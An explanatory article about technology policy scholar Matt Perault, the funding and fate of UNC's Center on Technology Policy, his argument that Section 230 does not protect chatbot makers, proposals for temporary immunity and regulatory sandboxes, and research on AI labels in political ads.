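# The UNC Center on Technology Policy and Matt Perault's Work on AI Policy

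## Matt Perault, the UNC center and who paid for the work

Matt Perault is an American lawyer and technology policy specialist who heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. From 2022 to 2024 he ran the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's Center on Technology Policy (the UNC center), a small research group that wrote mainly for lawmakers. Before his academic posts he spent eight years at Facebook. He has argued that a chatbot's maker may well be liable for what the chatbot writes, that law should target harmful uses of AI rather than model development, and that Congress and the states should each keep to their own role in regulating AI.

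He makes these arguments to American legislators in person. In December 2024 he spoke to state officials in New Orleans and, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation*, made "the most strident case against comprehensive regulation" of anyone on the panels. Earlier that year his new employer had been a key opponent of a California bill on the safety of the most powerful future models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

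### Career

Perault earned a law degree at Harvard and a master's in public policy at Duke, clerked for the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and consulted for the World Bank. He then served as counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up in 2008 to monitor the bank bailout. In the a16z podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he says he worked at Facebook from 2011 through 2019.

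At Facebook, he headed global policy development, which covered competition, law enforcement and human rights. He also oversaw public policy for WhatsApp, the headset maker Oculus and Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research, the company's AI lab, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Matt Perault* profile. So he was handling AI policy for a large developer at least three years before ChatGPT came out. In July 2019, he testified in Congress on competition in the technology sector, according to Competition Policy International's *Matthew Perault*.

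That October, Duke University opened a Center on Science & Technology Policy and announced Perault as its director in the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *Duke Launches Center to Explore Science and Technology Policy*. He told Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy that a university could help turn worries about technology services into concrete policy options. He took the same idea to UNC, where he became a professor of the practice, a post for teachers whose career has been outside academia. While teaching, he also ran a consultancy, Open Water Strategies, from 2021 to 2024, according to The Org's *Matt Perault*.

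He said on the podcast that he joined a16z in November 2024, and Axios (2024) listed the move in its job changes column on December 6. He still held the post in March 2026, when he appeared in CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026).

### The center at UNC

The UNC center opened on April 21, 2022, inside the university's School of Information and Library Science. Its motto was "To Craft Public Policy for a Better Internet", and its work was to find gaps in lawmakers' knowledge and write policy proposals to fill them. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* describes plans for policy briefs, research papers and podcasts. Students were to help with research and events, and the center hoped to train some of them for careers in the field.

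The UNC center's staff page, *About the Center on Technology Policy*, lists three people: Perault; Tracy Velez, an executive assistant; and J. Scott Babwah Brennen, a communication scholar who led the work on online expression, misinformation and political advertising. Brennen had also worked at Perault's center at Duke. The center's view on a question was therefore usually the view of Perault and Brennen.

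The center's first publication, released with the launch, was a guide for state lawmakers on regulating online content. Its first public event followed on April 29. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy* lists the panelists as a Virginia state delegate, a UNC law professor, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology (a digital rights group) and Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The center's later publications included annual surveys of state technology laws and a report on AI in political advertising.

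The center's fate is harder to establish. Brennen went to New York University, where he directs a body also called the Center on Technology Policy (the NYU center), according to Tech Policy Press' *Scott Babwah Brennen*. When Axios reported Perault's new job, it also mentioned a senior fellowship at his old center, which it described as "now at NYU", suggesting that the center had moved. The publications also suggest this. Brennen and Perault (2023), in *The State of State Technology Policy*, reviewed the year's state laws for the UNC center. A year later, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics published a report with the same title, *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), and called it "our third in this series."

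Yet the UNC center's home page, *Our Mission*, was still online in September 2025, with its mission in the present tense and no notice of a closure or a move. Neither university appears to have announced one. Most likely, the people and the main report series moved to NYU and the UNC center lapsed. The NYU center is formally a separate body. The National Security Institute's *Matt Perault* profile lists him as a senior fellow at the NYU center while he works for a16z.

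### Funders and published positions

UNC-Chapel Hill named eleven funders at the launch. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom were seven of them, and an eighth was Cisco's giving fund. The other three were the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. The announcement does not give amounts, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether the center depended on any one funder.

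Under its ethics statement, the center sought money from varied sources, refused any gift that came with a promised policy position, statement or piece of advocacy, regularly published its donors' names and worked with the university's integrity office. These rules are real safeguards against a company paying for a conclusion. They do less about the ordinary way money shapes research. A director who needs next year's grant may pick topics that no donor minds, without promising anyone anything. Varied funding made it hard for any single company to steer the center toward its own agenda, since Apple and Meta fight over privacy and Meta and TikTok fight over users. But it gave no protection against the preference all eight companies share for light regulation over heavy.

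The ethics statement covered gifts to the center, not Perault's consulting fees, which went to Open Water Strategies. His public biographies from those years mention the consultancy but not its clients, which is normal for consultants. Readers can therefore check his articles against the donor list but not against his clients' interests.

The donor list allows some checking. UNC-Chapel Hill opened its launch announcement with questions the center would take up, including how to deal with security threats from foreign technology products "without depriving people of apps they use daily." TikTok, the obvious app in question, was also one of the funders. The question is fair, and people with no TikTok money were asking it, but its wording presents a ban as a harm to avoid from the start.

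A clearer case came in August 2024, when ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, ran a symposium on large technology companies' investments in AI startups. Antitrust agencies in the United States and Europe were looking into these deals. Perault wrote that there was little sign of harm to competition and that the investments were more likely helping it. He saw the real danger in rules that would make it harder for startups to compete with large companies, and he wanted the agencies to focus on those. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and both investors had funded his center. His biography on ProMarket's *Matt Perault* page lists Facebook and his consulting but not the center's donors.

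The law professor Stacey Dogan took the other side in the same symposium with *The Case for Vigilance in AI Markets* (Dogan, 2024). She accepted that AI markets might be competitive for now, so a reader could accept Perault's facts and still agree with her. She argued that large technology companies will try to monopolize parts of the market if they get the chance. An investigation is therefore useful even before anyone has done harm, in her view, because it deters misconduct and teaches regulators what to look for.

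The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, later reported on these partnerships. According to ProMarket, it found that Microsoft and Amazon had in effect tied their investments to commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to spend money on the investors' own cloud services, which made it hard for smaller cloud companies to win that business. This is evidence of harm in the cloud computing market. It doesn't show whether the deals also hurt competition among AI developers, which was Perault's main concern, and the money may well have helped there. Still, it was too early to conclude that there was "little indication" of harm, because the agencies had only begun to examine the deals.

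Other positions fit the donors' interests less well. In his best-known article on AI, Perault concludes that Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for other people's content, probably does not protect chatbot makers. Google, Meta and Microsoft all offer chatbots and are unlikely to have welcomed that conclusion, although in the same article he looks for ways to limit the damage. His opposition to broad AI statutes also fits those interests poorly, because some large technology companies have supported broader regulatory frameworks in the states, as Pluribus News noted.

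Perault was writing sympathetically about technology companies before the UNC center was founded in 2022. In an earlier ProMarket article, he argued that Frances Haugen's 2021 leak of internal Facebook documents would make companies' decisions worse, because they would cut back their internal research. It is hard to see how the center's donors could have caused that opinion. More plausibly, companies gave money to someone whose views they already knew and liked. This kind of selection tilts the field even when every scholar is honest, because the scholars who get centers are those whose views companies like.

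The donor list is a poor guide to whether a given argument is sound. When Perault publishes a reading of a statute, readers can check it against the text, regardless of who funded his work. Funding matters more when readers have to trust his judgment, such as that the evidence of harm is thin, that a compliance cost is "enormous", or that one danger deserves attention before another. The ProMarket article rests mostly on judgments like these.

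Brennen's later work offers a rough comparison, because he co-wrote the UNC center's reports with Perault and shared its donors. "A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating", a May 2025 piece listed on his page at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, attacked a proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws and credited those laws with protecting consumers. By then, Perault had moved to a firm that wanted a narrower role for the states. The two men had the same funding history but took different sides, which counts against any simple claim that the donors determined the conclusions and fits somewhat better with an explanation based on their current employers.

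### a16z and Little Tech

Perault oversees AI policy strategy at a16z and, according to his a16z biography, "helps portfolio companies navigate the AI policy landscape." The firm owns part of those companies, so it has a direct financial interest in the rules he works on. Requiring AI developers to test, document or disclose adds to their costs, and his job includes arguing against many such requirements. Nobody hides this interest, and readers can allow for it more easily than they could for the interests of a university center's eleven donors.

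The firm says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for startups and small technology companies. It published a Little Tech agenda in July 2024, four months before Perault arrived. He says that reading it changed how he saw policy meetings, because he began to notice that no startups were in the room when people proposed another disclosure duty. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, sums up the agenda by comparing five people in a garage with a trillion-dollar company, and says the five cannot meet requirements designed for a compliance team of a thousand. Perault adds that many of the firm's companies have no general counsel or head of policy, so they cannot even follow the bills in fifty states.

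This is a convincing description of very small companies. Exempting small companies would be an easy remedy, but the firm does not regard that as enough. Perault says people often tell him not to worry about a proposal because it covers only three, five or seven companies. That does not reassure him, because a16z wants a market in which many companies build the most advanced models. This is a coherent position about competition, but it benefits startups that have become, or hope to become, much larger. "Little" describes how such companies start better than what a16z hopes they will become. The firm also invests in later-stage companies. Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) reported that the firm's new head of global affairs, a former deputy national security advisor, would begin with its growth-stage companies.

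McCune acknowledges that a16z is active in politics and says it is "not hiding that." He defends this by saying that the other side, effective altruism, started earlier and spent far more than the industry, funding think tanks and nonprofits for ten years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and evidence to do the most good, and it has long paid for work on AI risk. McCune gives no figures for either side. Even if he is right that a16z is outspent, that has no bearing on whether its proposals would protect anyone.

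Perault himself gives a more substantial answer to the charge of self-interest. He says a16z's funds run in ten-year cycles, so the firm gains nothing from one good year and needs a market that is still healthy when the fund pays out. If people encounter scams, or come to think that AI is bad for democracy or for the places they live, they will avoid the products and the investments will suffer. In his view, the firm therefore has a financial reason to want rules that protect people. McCune says he cannot think of a portfolio company for which the firm argues for no regulation at all.

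The argument works for some harms. A customer cheated by a chatbot can stop paying, and a wave of such customers would hurt the whole sector within ten years. The argument works much less well when the victim is not a customer. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, or who is wrongly screened out of a job by an employer's software, has no subscription to cancel. Nor does the argument cover harms that take longer than a fund's life to appear or that nobody can trace to a particular product. And a firm can sincerely want a trustworthy market while preferring that other investors' companies pay to create it. The ten-year horizon is therefore a reason to believe a16z when it says it wants some rules, but not much of a reason to think it would choose the right ones.

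Published criticism that names Perault or the UNC center appears to be scarce, and most complaints about money concern a16z or the industry as a whole. The plainest rebuttal of him by name comes from the New Orleans conference, where he told the officials that the risk assessments in Colorado's AI law made it much harder for startups to enter the market. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont who was planning a bill on Colorado's model, was in the audience and was not persuaded. She told Pluribus News that industry always wants lawmakers to wait for demonstrated harm, and that they had already waited with social media and data privacy. She did not mention his employer's investments, and her objection would apply equally to a speaker with no money at stake.

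## Section 230, chatbot liability and temporary rules

Section 230 protects online services by barring courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Perault (2023) predicted in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* that chatbot makers would mostly lack this protection. The article ran in Lawfare, an online legal publication. It later appeared in the Journal of Free Speech Law's symposium on AI, according to a post titled *Journal of Free Speech Law* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors.

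### Who develops a chatbot's text

When a company raises Section 230 in court, the judge asks three questions:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app?
2. Is the plaintiff trying to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did another information content provider supply the content?

A single "no" defeats the defense. Perault's article is about the last question, and his argument goes like this:

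- Section 230 protects a company only for content that came from someone else.
- Anyone responsible even "in part" for developing content is a provider of that content.
- A language model that drafts text on request, or summarizes search results, develops the text at least in part.
- So the company that offers the model cannot use Section 230 when someone sues over the text.

The first two steps come almost directly from the statute. Perault added the step about drafting and summarizing, and he supports it by contrasting chatbots with Twitter, which does not draft its users' tweets, and Google, where most results simply identify existing websites. He also cites Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that week that AI-generated poetry and polemics fall outside the law. Gorsuch then added "Let's assume that's right" and moved on, so his remark was not a ruling. Chris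 Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it does not cover chatbots, according to Reason.

Perault thinks Section 230 may cover some uses of language models, depending on what the product does. Suppose a website falsely accuses a plumber of fraud, and a search tool uses a language model to find and highlight the accusing sentence. Perault thinks a court might protect the search company because every word comes from the website.

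If a chatbot summarizes the page in new words and repeats the accusation, then on his reading the chatbot's maker has developed the summary in part and loses the defense. This is the difficult case, because the false accusation came from the website even though the wording is new.

Finally, suppose no website has ever accused the plumber, but the chatbot invents a fraud conviction when a user asks about her. Nobody else supplied the accusation, so the chatbot's maker cannot attribute it to another provider.

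### Miers's objection

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied in a Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She mainly argued that courts interpret "in part" more narrowly than Perault does. In a case against Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, a federal appeals court held that a website becomes a developer only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost protection for its allegedly discriminatory drop-down options but kept it for what users wrote in a blank "additional comments" box.

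Miers thinks a chatbot resembles the comments box because it produces nothing until a user prompts it, and its output derives from other people's writing in the training data. She adds that courts have protected algorithmic search suggestions and Google's automatically generated snippets, the short extracts under search results.

This "material contribution" test is a serious problem for Perault's argument about the summary case. If the chatbot faithfully restates the website's accusation, the unlawful part still comes from the website, and new wording alone may not make the chatbot's maker a developer. Perault's claim that it is "difficult to imagine" a court ruling for the company here therefore looks too confident.

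The same test counts against Miers's argument when the chatbot invents the accusation, because the falsehood makes the text unlawful and the model supplied it. A claim that nobody had made cannot have come from the training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes this point, though its author has a stake in it as a lawyer for Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is suing Google over its chatbots' statements.

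In the comments under her article, Miers conceded that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and relied instead on the user's prompt. That argument works fairly well when a user tells a chatbot to write that the plumber is a thief, but badly when a user asks an innocent question and gets a false answer. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, argues that even if the user, the people who wrote the training data and the company all count as co-creators, the company is still responsible "in part".

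### The costs of full liability

Perault predicted that chatbot makers would lose the protection of Section 230. He was not recommending this, and he thought much of the result would be bad.

Perault accepts that liability would push engineers to design safer products, but he worries about how companies would respond to lawsuits under federal law and the laws of fifty states. They might keep language models out of some products, restrict them to vetted users, or withdraw from some states. To be safe, they would block lawful speech as well as unlawful speech. Google and Microsoft could pay for lawyers, but many startups could not, so the largest companies would gain an advantage.

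He offered no data for these forecasts. The first prominent case gives some support to his point about startups. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT responded to a journalist's query with a claim that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. OpenAI won in May 2025, but a small company could run out of money during two years of litigation, even if it eventually won.

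Immunity helps with this only if it ends a lawsuit early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes a recent decision that makes that less likely. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230. A company with a good defense may now have to fight the rest of the case before a higher court considers that defense. Any new immunity on the same model would therefore save startups less than seemed likely in 2023, unless Congress also provided for quick appeals.

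### Three ways to change the law

Perault says the goal is to make companies bear costs that match the social harm of their products, without immunizing them entirely. He considers three ways to do this.

Congress could delete "in part" from Section 230's definition of a content provider, so that only someone responsible "in whole" for content would qualify. Perault thinks this would protect chatbot makers whenever the model was responding to a prompt. It would also widen protection for every other online platform, when most lawmakers wanted to narrow it.

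Congress could instead explicitly exempt language models when they generate text in response to a query, leaving the rules for the rest of the internet unchanged. But Perault thinks this exemption is too broad, because the law should give companies enough reason to prevent illegal output. He considers pairing either change with something each party wants. For Democrats, that could be removing the Section 230 defense in state civil rights cases, and for Republicans, adding liability for taking down conservative speech. He warns that these additions have drawbacks.

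Perault tentatively preferred a separate law with a narrow immunity that would expire after two years. Companies could still be liable in certain cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes. The law would let them share data with researchers and would protect both sides if they followed privacy rules. Government-funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community organizations would study the models' effects, including whether they harmed marginalized groups or censored particular political views, and then recommend a permanent rule. Perault doubted that Congress would pass this option or either of the other two.

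A more serious problem for the plumber is that defamation is normally handled through civil suits under state law, so an exception for federal crimes doesn't help her. In *Experimenting with experimentation*, Brennen and Perault (2024) revised the idea in a way that would. A company would be immune from liability for responses to prompts unless the plaintiff could show that the company was "solely responsible" for the content. Their example of sole responsibility is a chatbot that invents a defamatory claim.

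This is a better proposal, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, in which Perault thought that limiting liability to those responsible "in whole" would protect a chatbot maker whose model had answered a prompt. An invented accusation also answers a prompt, and "solely" means much the same as "in whole". The company may be solely responsible because the user's innocent question adds nothing to the lie, but then simply deleting "in part" would also have left it liable for invented accusations. Brennen and Perault want to test whether courts and companies can work with such a fine distinction, and they say the exception is not viable if fear of lawsuits still stops companies from building useful tools.

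Public Knowledge agrees with Perault about the current law but opposes a new liability shield. It argues that companies should pay for the harms they cause, and that lawsuits are one of the few checks on AI products while broader regulation is missing. It responds to the point about small companies by comparing them to small restaurants, which are less able than a national chain to afford a food-poisoning suit but should not be held to a lower safety standard for that reason.

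That answers the argument about competition well, but the argument about speech less well. If a company stops its chatbot from discussing politicians' real criminal records because it might get one wrong, people lose true information, a problem that has no equivalent in kitchens. Still, defamation law already leaves room for honest error, since a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Public Knowledge is also willing to reconsider if frivolous suits hold back clearly useful products.

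### Trying out a rule

The two-year immunity grew out of an idea that Perault held before ChatGPT existed. In *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation* (2022), Perault and Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argued that lawmakers should try out technology rules before making them permanent. Nobody knows in advance what a privacy or speech law will do. Congress also rarely revisits such laws, so each side fights as though the result will last a lifetime, which makes compromise harder.

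Perault and Woods want an experiment to produce data, limit participants' liability, run for a fixed time and follow the basic rules of science, with a clear hypothesis and random assignment where possible. The immunity plan meets most of these conditions but lacks a comparison group. If every chatbot maker received immunity at once and defamation complaints doubled over the next two years, an audit committee could count the complaints but could not easily tell whether the immunity, growth in users or a change in the models had caused the increase.

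Their preferred format is the regulatory sandbox. A regulator decides which products are eligible and which rules it can relax, and companies apply to take part. Admitted companies test their products on real customers for a limited period while the regulator collects data. Afterwards the state may change its rules or require the companies to comply in full. Britain's financial regulator started the modern version in 2016, and more than 50 other countries have followed, by Brennen and Perault's count. Arizona was the first American state to adopt one, in 2018, according to Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate*.

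Chatbot immunity would go further than many sandboxes. The British regulator can waive some of its own rules or promise not to enforce them, but it cannot set aside other national laws. Perault's plan would take away an injured person's right to sue. A similar issue came up in 2019, when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a sandbox that would purportedly have protected companies from private lawsuits too. A coalition of 21 state attorneys general objected that the bureau had no authority to grant that protection.

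Perault and Woods respond to the worry that such experiments are unethical by comparing them to medical trials, which doctors run even when lives are at stake. They add that failing to act can also do harm. But the plumber, unlike a patient in a clinical trial, has not agreed to take the risk, and she may never have used the chatbot that defames her. Brennen and Perault concede that a policy experiment may not be able to get everyone's consent, and they rely on time limits and oversight to keep the harm small. A fund to compensate people hurt during the experiment would address much of the objection, but neither article proposes one.

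Temporary relief may also outlast its deadline. Some Republicans have pushed for permanent sandboxes, and companies that build a business around an immunity will lobby to keep it. But in the one clear American example, the relief did end. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted its sandbox policies in 2019 and let them expire in 2022 because its new leaders saw too little benefit to consumers. An expiry date can therefore work, at least when the officials in charge oppose the program.

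Brennen and Perault found few empirical studies of sandboxes' results. One suggests that companies in the British sandbox raised 15% more capital over the following two years and were 50% more likely to raise any. This does not show that customers were better off, and investors' enthusiasm could partly reflect what critics call "riskwashing", in which a regulator makes a product look safer than it is. In the United States, Nevada's business department reported in 2022 that the country's sandboxes had attracted few participants.

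These findings come mostly from finance. Utah has a sandbox for AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* praises the state for "leading the way" in policy experiments, but this praise does not show what the sandbox has achieved. The useful evidence would be a comparison of complaints, injuries and new products inside and outside the sandbox.

### What courts and Congress have done

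Perault expected Congress not to act while the courts decided who was liable, and he was largely right about Congress. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 immunity for claims about generative AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Neither that bill nor any version of Perault's temporary immunity appears to have become law, and in 2026 judges were still using Section 230's old wording.

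Courts took longer to consider whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content than Perault might have expected, partly because AI companies avoided the question. In the Walters case, OpenAI relied on ordinary defamation law instead. The judge agreed that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and found no negligence or actual malice, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* plausibly explains the strategy by noting that a company that can win without Section 230 has no reason to risk a ruling that the law does not apply. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, also did not raise Section 230 in its defense in a suit over a teenager's death. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court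 had yet ruled on the question.

OpenAI eventually invoked Section 230 after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, blamed ChatGPT for his death. The company argued that the law barred their claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

In the ruling closest to Perault's argument, a federal judge in California refused in March 2026 to dismiss Bouck v. Meta under Section 230. The plaintiffs had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and they alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. The judge wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, but "that language is still the creation of Meta."

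The judge dismissed a similar suit, Suddeth v. Meta, on the same day; its plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The law professor Eric Goldman, who discusses both cases, writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that on one reading of Bouck, Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes.

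Together the two rulings distinguish between passing on someone else's content and writing some of it, almost exactly as Perault did. Bouck also counts against Miers's argument from the prompt, since these users had asked for something fraudulent and the judge still treated the new wording as Meta's. But it was one trial judge's decision, and he was assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case anyway, because of the same argument that had got the plaintiffs past Section 230. If Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and federal law bars suits of that kind under state law.

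Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further but has not settled the issue. He alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him. A Delaware judge allowed the case to continue in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google contested damages, publication and actual malice but did not raise Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

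Another suit may test the difficult case of AI summaries. Wolf River Electric is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google Search, which the company says cost it $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A German court has already held Google responsible for false claims in an AI Overview, which the court regarded as "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. The court's reasoning is close to Perault's view that whoever writes the summary is responsible for it, though the court was not applying Section 230.

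Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the question of authorship. They argue that a chatbot is a badly designed product, so their claim does not treat the company as a publisher. If courts accept this argument, the Section 230 defense fails no matter who wrote the chatbot's words. Perault paid little attention to this argument in his 2023 article. In the Character.AI case, a federal judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, but the parties settled before she ruled on their merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

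Perault's forecast that legal risk might keep language models out of some products looks weaker than his reading of the statute. Chatbot use has grown enormously since 2023. Google has added AI-written answers to its search engine and Meta has added a text generator to its advertising tools, though neither company had any assurance that Section 230 would protect it.

Immunity might still have made a difference. Companies have been working under uncertain liability, and none of these American suits appears to have ended in an award of damages, so companies have hardly faced the full liability that worried Perault. The growth of existing products also does not measure how many startups never opened or how many features lawyers stopped. In 2023 Perault asked researchers to measure those losses. Without that measurement, we cannot tell from the popularity of chatbots how many more useful products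 temporary immunity would have brought, or how many more people like Walters would have had no one to sue.

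## Regulating harmful uses instead of the technology

Before he joined a16z, Perault argued in his work on political advertising that the law should target harm rather than technology. In December 2023, eleven months before a presidential election, the UNC center released Brennen and Perault's *The new political ad machine*. Commentators were warning that generative AI would make deceptive ads cheaper, more realistic, better tailored to small groups of voters and more biased. Brennen and Perault reviewed existing research on political ads, online misinformation and bias in AI models to see which of these fears it supported.

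### AI in political ads

Brennen and Perault found little evidence that a single ad or a single piece of misinformation changes many minds, or that AI would alter this. Ads seem to affect turnout and donations more than opinions. They were more worried about local races, where few ads run, voters barely know the candidates and reporters pay little attention. They also thought AI-made ads might reproduce racial, gender and national biases. They doubted that watermarks or disclaimers would do much about these problems.

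In a summary for the Brookings Institution, Perault and Brennen (2023), in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, wrote that it "makes little difference" whether someone made a deceptive ad with AI or with Photoshop. Law should therefore target "electoral harms, not technologies". Half of their ten recommendations were about harms:

- outlaw voter suppression
- fund the enforcement of civil rights law
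- flood local races with accurate information
- teach people to recognize false content
- have the Federal Election Commission advise advertisers on bias

The other half of the recommendations were for governments to learn more by paying for studies of AI ads, running policy experiments, comparing liability rules, keeping public archives of political ads and making campaigns report what their vendors spend on advertising.

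The Photoshop comparison is fair for any one ad. But people also feared the number of fakes, and studies of older ads cannot show what happens when a county race gets two hundred fakes instead of two. The advice to the Federal Election Commission also departs from the principle of regulating harmful uses instead of the technology, since it singles out bias that comes from AI models. Brennen and Perault acknowledged large gaps in the research and asked readers to treat their conclusions with "curiosity, rather than certainty".

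### Experiments with AI labels

Brennen went on to test the disclaimers in an experiment, and he was the principal investigator when it was registered at UNC, according to UNC's *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment*. The NYU center published the results in October 2024. Perault was not an author. Brennen's co-authors were Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid, and more than 1,000 people took part, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

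Each participant watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried the label Michigan requires, which says the video has been "manipulated by technical means". Others carried Florida's label, which mentions generative AI, or had no label. The researchers also varied whether the candidate seemed to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. Participants then rated the candidate's appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

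The labels hurt the candidates who used AI. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. People lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party and nonpartisan candidates, but not of candidates from the opposing party, whom they already rated poorly. When an attack ad carried a label, the attacker's ratings fell and the target's did not change. Participants were least supportive of the approach most states had chosen, requiring labels only on deceptive uses.

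Because the ads were otherwise similar, the experiment is good evidence that the labels changed the ratings. It is much weaker evidence about elections, because participants didn't already know the candidates and gave their ratings just after seeing an ad, rather than voting weeks later. The results probably apply best to local races, where voters often know as little about the candidates as the participants did. They also slightly complicate the 2023 report, because if ads mainly work by getting a candidate's own supporters to vote and donate, a label that puts off those supporters may matter more than its small effect suggests.

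A later experiment by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found a similar penalty. It used two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without. Approval dropped sharply when a disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in finding that disclaimers do damage, but the result fits Brennen's. A campaign that labels a harmless use of AI loses approval, which gives other campaigns a reason not to disclose theirs.

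Campaigns seem to rarely disclose their use of AI. Brennen's team at NYU spent months looking for AI in 2024 campaign material and found only 71 examples. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) concluded in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that there was too little data to say whether AI had mattered. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) searched far more widely in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, running detection software on websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images, and the share rose over time. The researchers found one disclosure on all the websites and none in 505 X posts with flagged images.

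Some of those images may not have contained AI content, since the detector wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of the genuine images in a check on 340 images. Most state laws also cover only deceptive content shortly before an election, so not disclosing AI use is often legal. Still, Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between a state's having such a law and how much AI content its candidates used. Candidates for federal office used slightly less under these laws, though the study can't show that the laws were the reason. These findings support the UNC center's doubts about labels, but they don't show that the center's own recommendations would have worked better, since hardly anyone has tried them.

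### The case for regulating use

By January 2025 Perault was at a16z and applied the same principle to AI in general. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, relied on four premises:

1. Law has traditionally governed what people do with a technology, not how engineers build it.
2. Existing law already prohibits most of the harm people might do with AI.
3. Rules on model development do not protect consumers directly.
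4. Those rules are hardest on startups.

He concluded that lawmakers should enforce the laws they have, add new ones where evidence shows a risk, and leave model development alone.

His main historical example is the internet. Congress put no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, but people who broke the law online were still liable. Similarly, a person who attacks someone with a hammer is punished, though no special law governs how hammers are made.

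Carmakers, by contrast, have to meet safety standards before anyone drives their cars, and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a pill. Rob Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, tried to use cars to support Perault's position in ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*. He said regulators don't tell carmakers how to weld, only how strong the joint must be. That is a good argument against dictating how developers train their models. But carmakers have to meet the strength standard before anyone drives the car, so the example also supports requiring a model to pass a safety test before release, which is the kind of duty Perault usually opposes.

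Whether AI is more like a hammer or a drug depends on how easy its dangers are to foresee. A hammer's dangers are obvious, but patients can't tell what a pill will do, and developers often don't know what a new model can do until someone tests it.

### Where existing law is enough

Suppose a swindler uses AI to clone a young man's voice, then phones his grandmother and asks for bail money. This is fraud whatever tool he used. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* compares prosecuting such people with asking every developer to assess whether a fraudster might misuse their tool, and calls the second approach a "bank shot". The firm is mostly right here. Voice cloning has many honest uses, and an assessment written a year earlier won't help the police find the caller. But a developer might still prevent some calls that no prosecutor could punish, for instance by checking that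 the speaker has agreed to the cloning.

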